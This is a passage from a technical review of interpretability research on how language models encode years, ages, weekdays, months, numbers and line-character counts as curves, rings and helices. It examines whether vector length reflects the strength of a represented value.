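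When Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes to only the first few principal components, the predicted dates were in the right order well before their values were close to correct. They think that the model has its own time coordinate and that the probe needs extra parameters to convert it into calendar years. A bent or unevenly spaced curve could produce the same result. The probe's constant also may not transfer between kinds of work. When they left one type of entry out of the entertainment list, the error for Llama-2-70b rose from 0.159 to 0.271 but the ranking stayed good, which suggests that the whole scale shifted.

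To find out whether the model uses the direction, they looked for neurons whose weights point nearly the same way as the probe. One neuron in Llama-2-7b has a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. They gave the model prompts saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19", held the neuron's activation at a series of fixed values, and tracked the probabilities of the next token. Changing this neuron alone could change the predicted decade in all three cases.

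### Pushing birth years up and down

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, extended this kind of test to birth years, populations and other numeric properties. For each of six properties, they asked Llama 2 13B about 1,000 well-known people or places and recorded the activation vector at the last token of the name. They used the model's own answers as labels, whether right or wrong. They then applied partial least squares, a regression method that finds the few directions along which activations vary most closely with the labels. With seven directions, R² for birth years was 0.91, and for most properties two or three directions were enough to reach 80 per cent of the best score. Heinzerling and Inui point out that these subspaces still have more dimensions than necessary, since one is enough to represent a year.

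Their definition of a monotonic representation requires the vectors for different values to lie on a straight line. The difference between any two of these vectors must point along one fixed direction u, with larger values further along it. Because the definition constrains only differences, it applies whether or not the line passes through the origin.

They then added multiples of a single direction to the activations around the name, in five neighbouring layers. Without any edit, Llama 2 13B correctly gives 1902 as the birth year of the philosopher Karl Popper. As they pushed harder along the fifth direction, the answer moved to 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and finally 2012. Pushing the other way gave 1882 and then 1880. Across 100 people they had left out of the fitting, the rank correlation between the size of the push and the year was 0.84.

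The model's answers change very unevenly as the push gets stronger. Along the first direction, which correlates best with birth years, a moderate push moves the answer for Popper's birth year back to 1619, and a stronger one moves it forward to 1888. Pushing on the population of Zittau, a German town, moves the answer from 40,000 to 7.5 billion, about the population of the Earth. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the jumps and plateaus come partly from tokenisation and from numbers that are common in the training data. They conclude that activation space in this direction appears monotonic but not linear.

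The edits also change answers to other questions, which raises doubts about what feature each direction represents. The average rank correlation was 0.65 for the targeted property and 0.53 for the others in Llama 2 7B, and 0.85 and 0.58 in the 13B model. Some spillover is reasonable, since someone born later will usually die later. But Heinzerling and Inui suspect that several properties share directions for small and large numbers in general. If so, a high reading on a "birth year" direction could come from a large number of another kind.

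Adding a multiple of u changes only a vector's position along u. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this position affects the year, but it doesn't test what happens when the whole representation of a year gets weaker.

### Ages

There is little direct evidence on ages, and most of it concerns broad age groups. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) uses linear probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B to sort users into four age groups based on a conversation: under 13, 13 to 17, 18 to 64, and over 64. Such probes cannot show whether a 60-year-old lies further along a scale than a 30-year-old.

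Even their accuracy is hard to interpret. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports a classifier trained on counts of words and short letter sequences from the same synthetic conversations, without any pretrained language model. It scored 0.98 on age, as high as the published probe. Language models had written the conversations while playing users of a given age, so the wording revealed the age. The paper concludes that the published accuracies can't establish that the model represents its user, though they don't rule it out. A similar objection may apply to historical figures, since a name like "Blanche of Castile" already hints at the century.

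*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) gives its age probes an extra class for "no information". Studies rarely label whether a value is present separately from the value itself, as this one does, although the ages are again grouped.

*Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to studying age as a number. It plots activations of Llama3.3-70B for prompts about people of different ages, using UMAP, a method that lays out points in a plot so that close neighbours stay close. The ages form a bent curve that differs by gender, breaks between 17 and 18, and in some layers changes direction altogether. UMAP doesn't preserve lengths and can bend or tear a straight shape, so the plots are weak evidence about geometry and no evidence about strength. The break is more credible than the bends because it also appears for prompts about "he" and "someone" and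 matches the age of legal adulthood in many countries. None of these studies fits a continuous scale of ages and tests it as Gurnee and Tegmark did for years.

### Curves around the ruler

The same points can look straight in one projection and curved in another. *Fresh in memory* (2025) studies how recently a model saw something in training, an ordered quantity that no text mentions. The researchers fine-tuned a model on six data sets in turn and averaged the activations for each set. When they project the six averages onto an axis built from two of them, the points lie on a line in training order. In the plane of their first two principal components, the points form a slight curve. The first component accounts for 72 per cent of the variance and the second for 10.4 per cent.

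The years of the twentieth century lie on a more clearly curved path in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Modell and colleagues took activations from layer 7, used a sparse autoencoder to isolate the part related to years, and reduced it to three dimensions. They then linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours and measured each year's distance from 1900 along these links. The order of these distances matched the calendar almost perfectly, with a Spearman correlation over 0.99 and a Kendall correlation of 0.97. The Kendall figure means that about 98.5 per cent of all pairs of years were in the right order.

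Modell and colleagues first scaled every vector to length one, which discards intensity but shows whether different years have different directions. If the years had lain on a straight line running outward from the origin, the scaling would have collapsed them into a single point. They stayed spread out along a curve, so in this model different years do have different directions. A straight line that misses the origin would also stay spread out after scaling, but as an arc in a flat plane, whereas the observed curve bends into a third dimension.

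*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports similar curves for several other concepts. Each curve comes from varying one continuous quantity in a fixed sentence template and plotting the principal components.

### Other functions of the year

An ordinary probe is trained to predict the year. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) introduces the Manifold Probe, a method for finding which other functions of the year a linear readout can recover.

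The first stage searches for a function f of the year z and a linear readout of the activation vector x at the same time, so as to minimise the average of

(f(z) − w · x − b)²

The function must be smooth and have a mean of zero and a variance of one, because otherwise the search could settle on a function that is zero everywhere. After finding the most predictable function f₁, the method looks for the next most predictable one that is uncorrelated with f₁, and so on. The second stage works in the opposite direction. It regresses the activation vectors on each function, which gives a vector u for each one, showing how the activations change as that function changes. Together these describe a curve:

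φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

Modell applied the method to Llama 2-7b, using 29,503 songs, films and books from Gurnee and Tegmark's list, dated 1950 to 2020. At every layer, the most predictable function is very close to the year itself, and the probe predicts it about as well as an ordinary linear probe predicts the year, which confirms Gurnee and Tegmark's result. Several other functions are also linearly readable. When Modell rotated the first five functions so that each was close to zero over most of the period, they roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. The rotated functions have modest R² values, from 0.34 to 0.44.

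If years were evenly spaced along a straight line, every linear readout would be a straight-line function of the year, so none could rise for the 1970s and then fall again. If the year alone accounts for Modell's decade functions, the years must therefore lie on a bent curve. The method assumes that the year is independent of everything else the model represents about a work, which is doubtful for popular music and film. Disco belongs mostly to the 1970s, so a direction for disco would give a linear readout that peaks in that decade even if the years lay on a straight line.

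To test whether the model uses the curve, Modell turned its points into steering vectors. At the last token of a work's title, the experiment replaces the activation vector x with

x + αφ(z)

where z sets the target year and α sets the size of the push. The test used 1,400 works that the probe had not seen, 200 from each decade, and recorded the probability of every year from 1945 to 2025 as the model's completion. Steering had some success in moving completions towards the target year. It worked best at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on the decade of the work, weakened sharply after layer 15 and had no effect from layer 20 on. Except when the target was in the 1950s, the model remained about as likely as before to complete the prompt with a year.

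Modell kept α at 100. In the units of the fit, φ(z) is the year's estimated contribution to the vector, so the push is a hundred times that contribution. If distance along a straight line determined the year, such a push should far overshoot the target. Completions moved towards the target instead, which suggests that direction matters more than length, but a single value of α is not enough to establish this. One would have to keep z fixed and compare, say, α = 50, 100 and 200, to see whether a harder push makes the same year or a different year more probable.

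The curve also lacks a natural zero point. The method treats each activation vector as φ(z) plus a remainder, and adding a constant vector to φ(z) while subtracting it from the remainder leaves the sum unchanged. Modell resolves this by setting the average of φ to zero. The length of φ(z) depends on that choice, so it cannot serve as the strength of a year.

### Scoring one shape against another

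Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, approach the shape more directly. They specify seven candidates in advance, including a line, a semicircle, a circle, a logarithmic line and a set of separate clusters. Each candidate implies a distance between any two values. On a line, for example, 1900 is twice as far from 2000 as from 1950, while on a semicircle it is only 1.41 times as far, measured straight across. For each candidate, the method looks for a linear projection of the activations into three dimensions that reproduces these distances. It then measures the misfit, or stress, on examples left out of the fitting:

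S = (sum over pairs of (projected distance − ideal distance)²) / (sum over pairs of (ideal distance)²)

The experiment on years used sentences such as "Emma was born on the day Pius X became Pope" and had the model name the oldest of three people. A semicircle had the lowest stress in all five instruction-tuned models, which came from three families and ranged from 2 to 70 billion parameters. The shape with the lowest stress was different in each of the three base models. Two of them answered only about 1 per cent of the questions correctly, so they may not have recalled the years.

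In all eight models, a logarithmic line was the best fit for durations between one day and four years and for frequencies such as "every day". On this scale, the step from a week to a month is about as long as the step from a month to a few months. Tiblias and colleagues warn that this compression may be an artefact, because the labels in the data were themselves logarithmically spaced.

Competing shapes often score almost equally well, and the researchers had to repeat the fitting many times to separate them. Stress was much higher in a control test with randomised labels, so the method does not simply fit any shape to any data. The researchers suggest that models may hold several valid representations of the same quantity. The projection could explain some of these ties more simply. If both the year and a function that peaks in mid-century can be read linearly from a curve, then one projection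 of the curve is a straight line and another is a semicircle, and both fit well. The best-scoring shape is one that a linear map can extract from the activations, and it may differ from the shape that the vectors form in the full space. The method also cannot locate the zero point, because it uses only differences between vectors.

Tiblias and colleagues also added noise to the subspaces they had found. This lowered the model's accuracy far more than adding noise to random subspaces of similar size. They did this for dates within the year and times of day, so the test gives no direct evidence about historical years.

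A successful linear probe does not show that the underlying shape is flat. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes recover latitude and longitude, which give a flat map of the world. But when Tiblias and colleagues compared shapes for cities, a sphere fitted better than a flat sheet in all three models they tested. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports the same for stars. In six of seven models, a linear readout recovers positions in the night sky with R² of up to 65–85 per cent, although the stars' vectors lie on a sphere.

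### Do later years have longer vectors?

A general formula shows why a good fit does not settle what the number means. Suppose a linear probe reads the year y correctly from its full-strength vector v, so that w · v + c = y. At strength ρ the vector is ρv, and the probe outputs

w · (ρv) + c = c + ρ(y − c)

where c is the output when no year is present. The formula holds whatever the shape of the curve. A high R² on clearly stated or well-known dates tests the probe only near ρ = 1, where strength drops out.

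The shapes do differ in the lengths and directions of their vectors. For the years from 1900 to 2000, with c at 1900 for the first ruler and at 1950 for the other shapes, they make these predictions:

| Shape | Length from the zero point | Direction | Output for 1990 at half strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler that starts at the zero point in 1900 | Grows in proportion to years since 1900 | Same for every year | 1945 |
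| Offset ruler, closest to the zero point in 1950 | Shrinks until 1950, then grows | Changes with the year | 1970 |
| Arc or rippled curve at a fixed distance from the zero point | Constant | Changes with the year | 1970 |

A first measurement would therefore compare the lengths of the year vectors across all the directions in which they vary. The zero point could be the average activation on similar text that involves no year. If the vectors grow steadily longer with the year and keep the same direction, the value is a magnitude. Length alone can't establish this, because years placed along a line that misses the zero point and comes closest to it at 1900 would also have longer vectors for later years, but the direction of those vectors would change.

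The second measurement would use the same probe and keep the year fixed but weaken its presence, for example by changing "the film came out in 1990" to "the film may have come out in 1990". If the output stays at 1990, it measures only the value. If it moves towards c, it depends on both value and strength. The direction of the vector would still give 1990 on an arc or an offset ruler, but not on a ruler that starts at the zero point.

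Uncertainty about the year complicates this test. If a model represents "1900 or 2000" as the average of two unit vectors at the ends of a quarter circle, the result points at 1950 and has length 0.71. It looks like a weaker 1950, although the model may be quite certain that some year is involved. Experimenters would need some examples where the year is vague and others where it is exact but only loosely relevant.

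None of the studies above reports either measurement for years. Gurnee and Tegmark came closest to the second when they put ten random tokens in front of each name. The dates stayed the same, but R² fell surprisingly far. The representation may have become weaker, or the random tokens may have added interference that scattered the readings around the right year. R² alone cannot distinguish these explanations. If one fits a new probe to the altered prompts, a uniform weakening may not lower R², because the probe can compensate with larger weights. To tell the explanations apart, one would have to apply the original probe to the same names with and without the random tokens, and check whether its outputs slide towards a single year.

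## Studies of weekdays, months and other circular quantities

The evidence that a value corresponds to a direction is better for weekdays and months than for years. Engels and colleagues found days and months arranged in rings in two language models and showed that changing a position on a ring changes a model's answers. They also remarked that distance from the centre of the ring reflects intensity. If so, the angle encodes which day or month is represented and the length encodes how strongly, though the evidence for the length is much weaker than for the angle.

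### Finding rings among dictionary features

Engels and colleagues searched for features that need more than one dimension, starting from the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. If a model places a feature on a circle, an autoencoder could rebuild every point from a couple of directions, but both would have to be active on nearly every input, which the training penalty discourages. The autoencoder does better by learning many directions around the circle and using a few at a time. Neighbouring directions then point nearly the same way, so grouping a dictionary by cosine similarity should collect the directions that belong to one circle.

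They grouped about 25,000 dictionary features from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly half of them by eye. For layer 8 of Mistral 7B, a larger model, they linked each of 65,536 features to its two most similar neighbours and cut the weaker links, which left about 2,700 clusters. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from that cluster's features alone and plotted their principal components.

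Two tests then measured whether a cloud of points could be split into simpler features. The first looks for independent parts. A place's latitude and longitude often occur together, but if knowing one says nothing about the other, they are better described as two features. The *separability index* is

S = minimum over all rotations of I(a; b)

where a and b are the coordinates of the points after a rotation, and I is their mutual information, which is zero when they are independent. A ring scores high because its coordinates constrain each other at every rotation. When one is at its maximum, for example, the other must be zero.

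The second test checks for parts that never occur together. If a model had a separate direction for each breed of dog, most dogs would have a coordinate of zero along any one of them. The *mixture index* is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band around some straight line. Points spread around a ring score low. Seven tight clusters score higher than an unbroken ring because a line can always pass through two of them, which is one reason Engels and colleagues also looked for times of day between the weekdays.

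When Engels and colleagues multiplied the two scores, the GPT-2 clusters for days, months and twentieth-century years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. Another way of combining the scores put months 105th. The tests can narrow a search, but they don't single out the rings, and the researchers could not interpret some of the other high-scoring clusters. The tests are also statistical and do not involve the model's behaviour.

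Both models arrange the days and months in order around a ring. In Mistral 7B, the word "winter" lies between December and January, and a "weekend" position lies between Saturday and Sunday. So the ring seems to represent times of the week and year as well as the names of days and months.

GPT-2's representations of years also curve around in the same kind of plot, although 1900 and 1999 are not neighbours. A curved plot therefore doesn't prove that a variable is periodic, because the two ends of the curve may not join. On a closed loop, the distance from 1900 along the curve would shrink again after mid-century, but Modell and colleagues found that it keeps growing.

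### What the first component measures

The rings appear in the second and third principal components. Engels and colleagues call the first component an "intensity" direction, which appears in the plots as the circle's radius. They suggest thinking of the whole shape as a cone. This cone would be the raised ring, from which a linear readout can recover intensity.

However, this description is based on how the plots look. Engels and colleagues did not compare the first component with any independent measure of how strongly a text involves a weekday. The method also makes such a component likely, because every plotted point is a sum of similar directions with non-negative activations. When the activations rise together, the sum grows along the direction they share. The first component may simply measure the autoencoder's total response, which could depend on the surrounding words or on how well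 the dictionary covers a given day.

The tip of the cone is uncertain for a related reason. Engels and colleagues left out every input on which no feature in the cluster was active. The reconstruction of such an input would be exactly zero, so the tip follows from the autoencoder's arithmetic, and the model's own activations may lie elsewhere when a text involves no weekday.

The same kind of check would work for weekdays as for years. If the first component is intensity, "Tuesday" should have the same angle in "the meeting might be on Tuesday" as in "the meeting is on Tuesday", but lie closer to the tip.

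### The rings in three dimensions

A two-dimensional plot can make a bent loop look like a circle. Modell and colleagues took the Mistral 7B features for days and months, scaled every vector to length one, and plotted three principal components. The points form the familiar rings in the first two components, but they also rise and fall along the third. Because the scaling had already removed any differences in length, this third dimension must relate to which day or month the model represents and cannot be the axis of the cone.

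The bending matters little for reading the value, because the days still follow one another in order around the loop, but it matters more for measuring strength. If the vector for one day has length 1 and rises 0.5 out of the plane, its projection onto the plane has length √(1 − 0.25), or 0.87. A researcher who measures radius in the plane would conclude that this day is 13 per cent weaker than a day whose equally long vector lies in the plane. To avoid this error, the researcher has to include every direction in which the loop bends when measuring the radius, or calibrate it separately for each day.

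### Changing the day in a calculation

To find out whether models use the rings, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". With seven days and twelve months as starting points, and steps of up to one full cycle, there were 49 weekday prompts and 144 month prompts. The models answered this many correctly:

| Model | Weekdays (out of 49) | Months (out of 144) |
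|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing at random would give 7 correct answers for weekdays and 12 for months, so GPT-2 can't do the arithmetic even though it has the rings. Mistral's answer is one day too early in 13 of its 18 weekday errors and one month too early in 17 of its 19 month errors.

The intervention used Llama and Mistral. Engels and colleagues reduced the activations at the starting day's token to five principal components and fitted a linear probe from these to a circle, on which day number α has the coordinates

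(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

They then moved the model's activation to the point on the circle for a different day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts, so the position on the circle was the only information about the starting day left at that token. They measured the difference between the logits (the model's raw scores for possible next tokens) of the original answer and the answer for the new day.

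In early layers, this worked almost as well as copying the entire activation vector from a prompt about the new day, and usually better than copying all five principal components. The effect faded at around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the starting day to the last token of the prompt. A circle fitted in the plane the autoencoder found worked nearly as well. At layer 8 of Mistral, it changed the average logit difference to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the circle fitted to the prompts. The autoencoder's plane also transferred better between layers. It still gave −2.32 when applied at layer 6, whereas the circle fitted to the prompts at layer 8 had almost no effect there.

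Every replacement point in these tests was the same distance from the centre, so the tests did not measure the effect of radius. Engels and colleagues therefore also tried a grid of points in layer 5 of Mistral, with 100 angles and radii from 0 to twice the normal radius. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle, which supports the view that angle encodes identity. But they recorded only the highest-scoring answer at each point. Testing whether radius encodes intensity would also require measuring whether the model's confidence in its answer increases with radius.

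### A number as a height and several angles

Whole numbers have an order and no natural cycle, yet models represent them partly with circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers below 100. They model the vector for a number a as a linear function of nine quantities, namely a itself and the pairs

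cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With a single period, this is an ordinary helix, on which each number has a height and an angle. With periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, each number has a height and four angles. For example, 37 and 47 have the same angles on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, but they differ in height and are 36 degrees apart on the period-100 circle. The neighbours 37 and 38 are only 3.6 degrees apart on the period-100 circle but are on opposite sides of the period-2 circle. The short periods therefore separate neighbouring numbers, while the height and the longest period give the rough size.

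To check that the model uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a problem with the wrong first number, inserted their fitted vector for the right one, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, the actual activation vector raised it by 8.34, the full helix by 7.21, and the circles without the linear part by 6.83. A polynomial in the first number, with no periodic parts, raised it by only 3.09. A linear probe for magnitude would thus find a real ordering of the numbers, but the model depends more on the angles when it adds.

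The fitted helix did worse than the leading principal components on some other problems, namely integer division by 5, multiplication by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0. Kantamneni and Tegmark take this as a sign that the representation of numbers has further structure.

A helix fits poorly with the idea that scaling a vector changes only its strength. If the linear part starts from zero, halving the whole vector for 48 gives it the height of 24 but leaves all four angles at their values for 48, so the result is neither a clean 24 nor a weaker 48. A separate coordinate for presence, like the offset ruler's, would solve the problem, but the formula has no such term.

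### Adding months in base ten

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested how Llama 3.1 8B adds six months to August and found that the model treats August as the number 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. The findings above suggest a different method, in which a model turns August's position halfway around the ring of months.

For steps of up to one cycle, the model answers 82 per cent of month problems correctly, 92 per cent of weekday problems and 97 per cent of problems with hours on a 24-hour clock. Feucht and colleagues looked for parts of the activation vector that they could swap between prompts with predictable effects. Just before the neurons of layer 18 act on the last token, swaps of the starting month or the number of months succeeded over 95 per cent of the time. Just after, swaps of the starting month succeeded far less often, and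 swaps of the answer began to work. The same change occurred at layer 18 in ordinary addition.

They next copied activations between the two kinds of problem. When they inserted the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they inserted the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model output 14, or sometimes 114. In this direction it gave the predicted sum or the sum plus 100 in over 60 per cent of cases, and never a month. Month questions with sums of 9 and 21 led to different numbers even though the answer to both is September, so at this stage the model is treating a periodic variable as an ordinal one.

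The sums lie on circles with the periods of ordinary numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10, instead of 7 or 12. They depend mainly on 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in the layer. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero left it at 86 per cent. Feucht and colleagues could also steer the model to a different month by changing the angles on the number circles, though they had to make the radius ten times its normal size. They report only one scaling factor, so the experiment doesn't show how the answer changes with radius.

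The ring of months is present throughout the model at the token for the starting month. At the last token, probes do not reliably find a ring for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the model has done the addition. This is compatible with the interventions of Engels and colleagues, who changed the ring at the token for the starting day or month. Their results show that the model uses the ring to identify the starting day or month, but they don't show that it calculates the answer by rotating the ring.

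A monitor that checks for February on a ring at the last token would therefore miss it in layer 18, even though the model already has the sum that leads to February. A low reading there would not mean February is weakly present. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only problems that add time, so other models, or problems that subtract time, such as "four months before July", may involve the ring more directly.

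### Why text produces rings and open curves

If models don't need the rings for arithmetic, they may have them for another reason. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the shapes from how often words occur near each other. They start with word embeddings, simple models that assign each word one vector. In these models, the dot product of two word vectors approximates

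log(P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)))

where P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur together. The value is zero if they do so as often as chance would predict.

For month names, this quantity depends mainly on how far apart the months are. January and February occur together more often than January and August, and the pattern is much the same from any other starting month. Karkada and colleagues prove that such a symmetry produces sine and cosine waves. If x runs from −1 to 1 over the year, and the tendency to occur together decays exponentially with distance, the coordinates of a month are proportional to

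a₁ cos(πx), a₁ sin(πx), a₂ cos(2πx), a₂ sin(2πx), …

with aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ sets how slowly the tendency decays. The first pair of coordinates forms a circle. The later pairs have smaller amplitudes, so they do not appear in a plot of the top two components. They are not negligible, however. For σ = 1, which corresponds to half a year, the wave that repeats twice a year has 52 per cent of the amplitude of the first. Added as a third dimension, it bends the circle into a saddle, which explains why the rings look distorted from the side.

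Years follow the same principle, except that 1900 and 1999 are far apart and rarely occur together. The coordinates are still waves, but they do not complete whole cycles over the century, so the curve stays open. This explains why the timeline in GPT-2 is bent even though years are not cyclic.

The theory also predicts how long the vectors are. A vector's dot product with itself is its squared length, which under perfect symmetry is the same for every word in the family, so early and late years would be equally far from the origin. Subtracting the average vector makes the lengths unequal for years but not for months. Months form a closed loop, where every point is equally far from the average, while years form an open curve, whose ends are further away because they have neighbours on only one side. If the tendency to occur together decays over 50 years, the years at either end of a century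 are 52 per cent further from the average than the year in the middle. A researcher who centres the vectors and treats length as strength would therefore find the years at the ends of the century more strongly present, only because of their position on the curve.

The average month vector may be informative. Its squared length equals the average of the dot products between all pairs of months. If month names occur together more than chance would predict, the average vector is not zero, and all the months share a component. This component raises the ring of months away from the origin, and centring would remove it.

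These results on length follow from an idealised model of word embeddings. Karkada and colleagues show that the predicted shapes also closely match those observed in larger language models, but they have no proof for these models. Larger models also adapt their vectors to context. For example, the ring of months becomes rounder over the layers when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month.

Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two month names from the statistics of English Wikipedia, and the months still formed a ring in the right order. They get their positions from their associations with words such as "ski" and "beach", whose use also varies with the season. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and uses it to derive, for example, the circle of fifths among musical chords.

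A lack of dimensions may also be part of the explanation. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on data recording which of 10,000 words occur in a passage of Wikipedia. The vectors for the months formed a ring, with "Christmas" pointing towards December. As the autoencoder gained dimensions, the ring disappeared and the month vectors became nearly perpendicular to one another. A model with more dimensions could thus represent the same months as separate features, each with its own strength.

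In this setting, the ring consists of twelve features that are each present or absent, and a passage can mention several months. If it mentions January and July, their contributions cancel on a flat ring. A short vector in the plane may therefore mean that no month is present, one is weakly present, or several on opposite sides of the ring are fully present. The full vector still distinguishes these cases. Prieto and colleagues recovered the individual months with a linear decoder at an R² of 0.98, which would be impossible if the twelve vectors lay in a single plane.

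### When radius means degree

On a colour wheel, the angle gives the hue and the distance from the centre gives the saturation, with vivid red on the rim and grey in the middle. If a model used the same layout, the radius would represent how saturated the colour is, not how strongly the colour is present in the text. These two quantities can vary separately, since a text can plainly describe a dull red object or only hint at a vivid red one.

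To represent both, a model needs another coordinate. Let ρ be the strength of presence, s the saturation and θ the hue. One possible arrangement is

(ρs cos θ, ρs sin θ, ρ)

With red at an angle of zero, a red of saturation 0.5 at full strength is at (0.5, 0, 1), and a vivid red at half strength is at (0.5, 0, 0.5). They have the same radius in the plane and differ only in the third coordinate. Grey at full strength is at (0, 0, 1), so a colour can be present even when the radius is zero.

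Modell and colleagues put colour names from a public survey into a fixed sentence and obtained text embeddings from an OpenAI model. The embeddings form a loop in the order of the colour wheel, from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red. The experiment cannot show what radius means, because they had removed colours with low saturation and the vectors all have length one.

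Emotions raise the same problem. Psychologists often place them on a plane with axes for valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to excited. Irritation and fury lie in roughly the same direction from the neutral centre, with fury further out. Distance from the centre is the degree of emotion. It differs from arousal, since deep serenity is far from the centre but low in arousal. It also differs from presence, since "she was slightly annoyed" states a mild emotion plainly, while "he may have been furious" leaves a strong one in doubt.

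The emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 do not by construction separate the degree of an emotion from how strongly the model represents that the emotion is relevant. Their zero point is an average emotion, which is not necessarily the absence of emotion. If the reading for fear rises with the dose of Tylenol, either may have increased. An experiment could vary the two independently, for example by combining "slightly afraid" and "terrified" with both "she was" and "she may have been". If radius encodes degree, it should change between "slightly afraid" and "terrified" but stay the same between "she was" and "she may have been".

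## Sparse autoencoder activations as measures of strength

Engels and colleagues needed whole clusters of dictionary features to see the rings formed by days of the week and months, but researchers usually read such features one at a time. Like the features Elhage and colleagues describe, a dictionary feature has a fixed direction and a single activation, which is a natural candidate for a measure of strength. When the feature covers only part of a curve, however, its activation falls either when the property weakens or when the value moves to another part of the curve.

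### Why the activation rises and falls

Take a flat ring around the zero point, with a value at angle θ and strength ρ, and a dictionary feature that responds most to values at angle θ₁. On the ring, the weighted sum that the autoencoder computes is proportional to ρ cos(θ − θ₁). If the added constant were zero, the feature would be active on half of the ring, so the training penalty favours a negative constant that confines it to nearby values. If the weights double the cosine and the constant is −1, the activation is

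f = max(0, 2ρ cos(θ − θ₁) − 1)

At full strength, f is 1 when the value is at θ₁, 0.73 when it is 30 degrees away, 0.41 at 45 degrees, and 0 at 60 degrees or more. The feature's tuning curve, which plots its average activation against the value, is a hump. As the value moves around the ring, the activation rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, although the strength stays the same.

Changing the strength changes both the height and the width of the hump. A value at θ₁ with strength 0.71 gives an activation of 0.41, the same as a full-strength value 45 degrees away. At strength 0.75, the peak drops to 0.5 and the feature responds only to values within 48 degrees of θ₁. At half strength, it doesn't respond to any value. So this activation is not proportional to strength, even when the value stays fixed.

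On a raised ring the autoencoder can do better. The weights can subtract the component that all the values share, which grows with strength, so the constant can be zero:

f = max(0, ρ(2 cos(θ − θ₁) − 1))

The hump now has the same width at every strength, and for any one value the activation is proportional to strength. But the feature's activation still drops to zero when a full-strength value moves 60 degrees away.

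### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic researchers found a family of such humps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. Their study, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published in October 2025, concerns text with a fixed line width, such as old emails and source code. The model has to count the characters in each line, although its tokens don't include character counts. The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

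A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 recovers the character count with an R² of 0.985. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, this would mean a typical error of about five characters. However, the counts lie along a curve rather than a straight line. When the researchers averaged the layer 2 activations for each of the 150 counts, they needed six principal components to capture 95 per cent of the variance. The averages form a curve resembling a helix in the first three components and twist in a more complicated way in the other three.

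The dictionary features come from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with ten million features. Plotted against the character count, the average activations of ten of these features form smooth, overlapping humps that together cover the whole range. One feature is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. At most counts two features are active, and the humps get wider as the count increases. The ten features alone reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks near the features' directions. Identifying the count therefore requires comparing the activations of neighbouring features, because one activation alone doesn't determine it.

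The researchers also trained a separate probe for each count, and found that a probe's response falls as the count moves away from its own, then rises slightly at more distant counts. The similarities between the dictionary directions show the same pattern, which the researchers call ringing. Ringing comes from squeezing a long curve into a few dimensions. Because of it, a faint response from a probe may come from a count well outside its main range, as well as from a neighbouring one.

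Two experiments support the view that the model uses the curve. In the first, removing the six-dimensional subspace had a large effect on the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. The second used a prompt whose last line had 42 characters. The researchers subtracted the average activation for the actual count and added the average for a different count, at the last two tokens in three early layers. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

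The researchers summarise the model's estimate by the nearest point on the curve, "and its confidence in that estimate by the magnitude of π(x)", where π(x) is the projection of the activation onto the six dimensions. The patching experiment supports using the nearest point as the estimate, but no experiment in the paper tests whether the magnitude measures confidence. The patches exchange one count's average for another's and never change a vector's magnitude while keeping the count fixed. In the discussion, the researchers list the model's handling of uncertainty in its counting among the questions they did not study.

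Some of the counting features also respond to a second variable. Three of them cover roughly 20 to 45 characters, but one is active at every line width, another responds more at long widths, and the third responds more when the count is close to the limit. Reformatting the same text to a different width could therefore lower the activation of one of these features, even if the model represented the same count just as strongly.

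### Brackets, indents, tables and magnitudes

Character counts may be an unusually tidy case, since the model breaks lines often and well. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar structure in four other tasks: tracking the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, the row and column of a table cell, and the order of magnitude of a number. They studied Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B, but ready-made sparse autoencoders existed only for the Gemma models.

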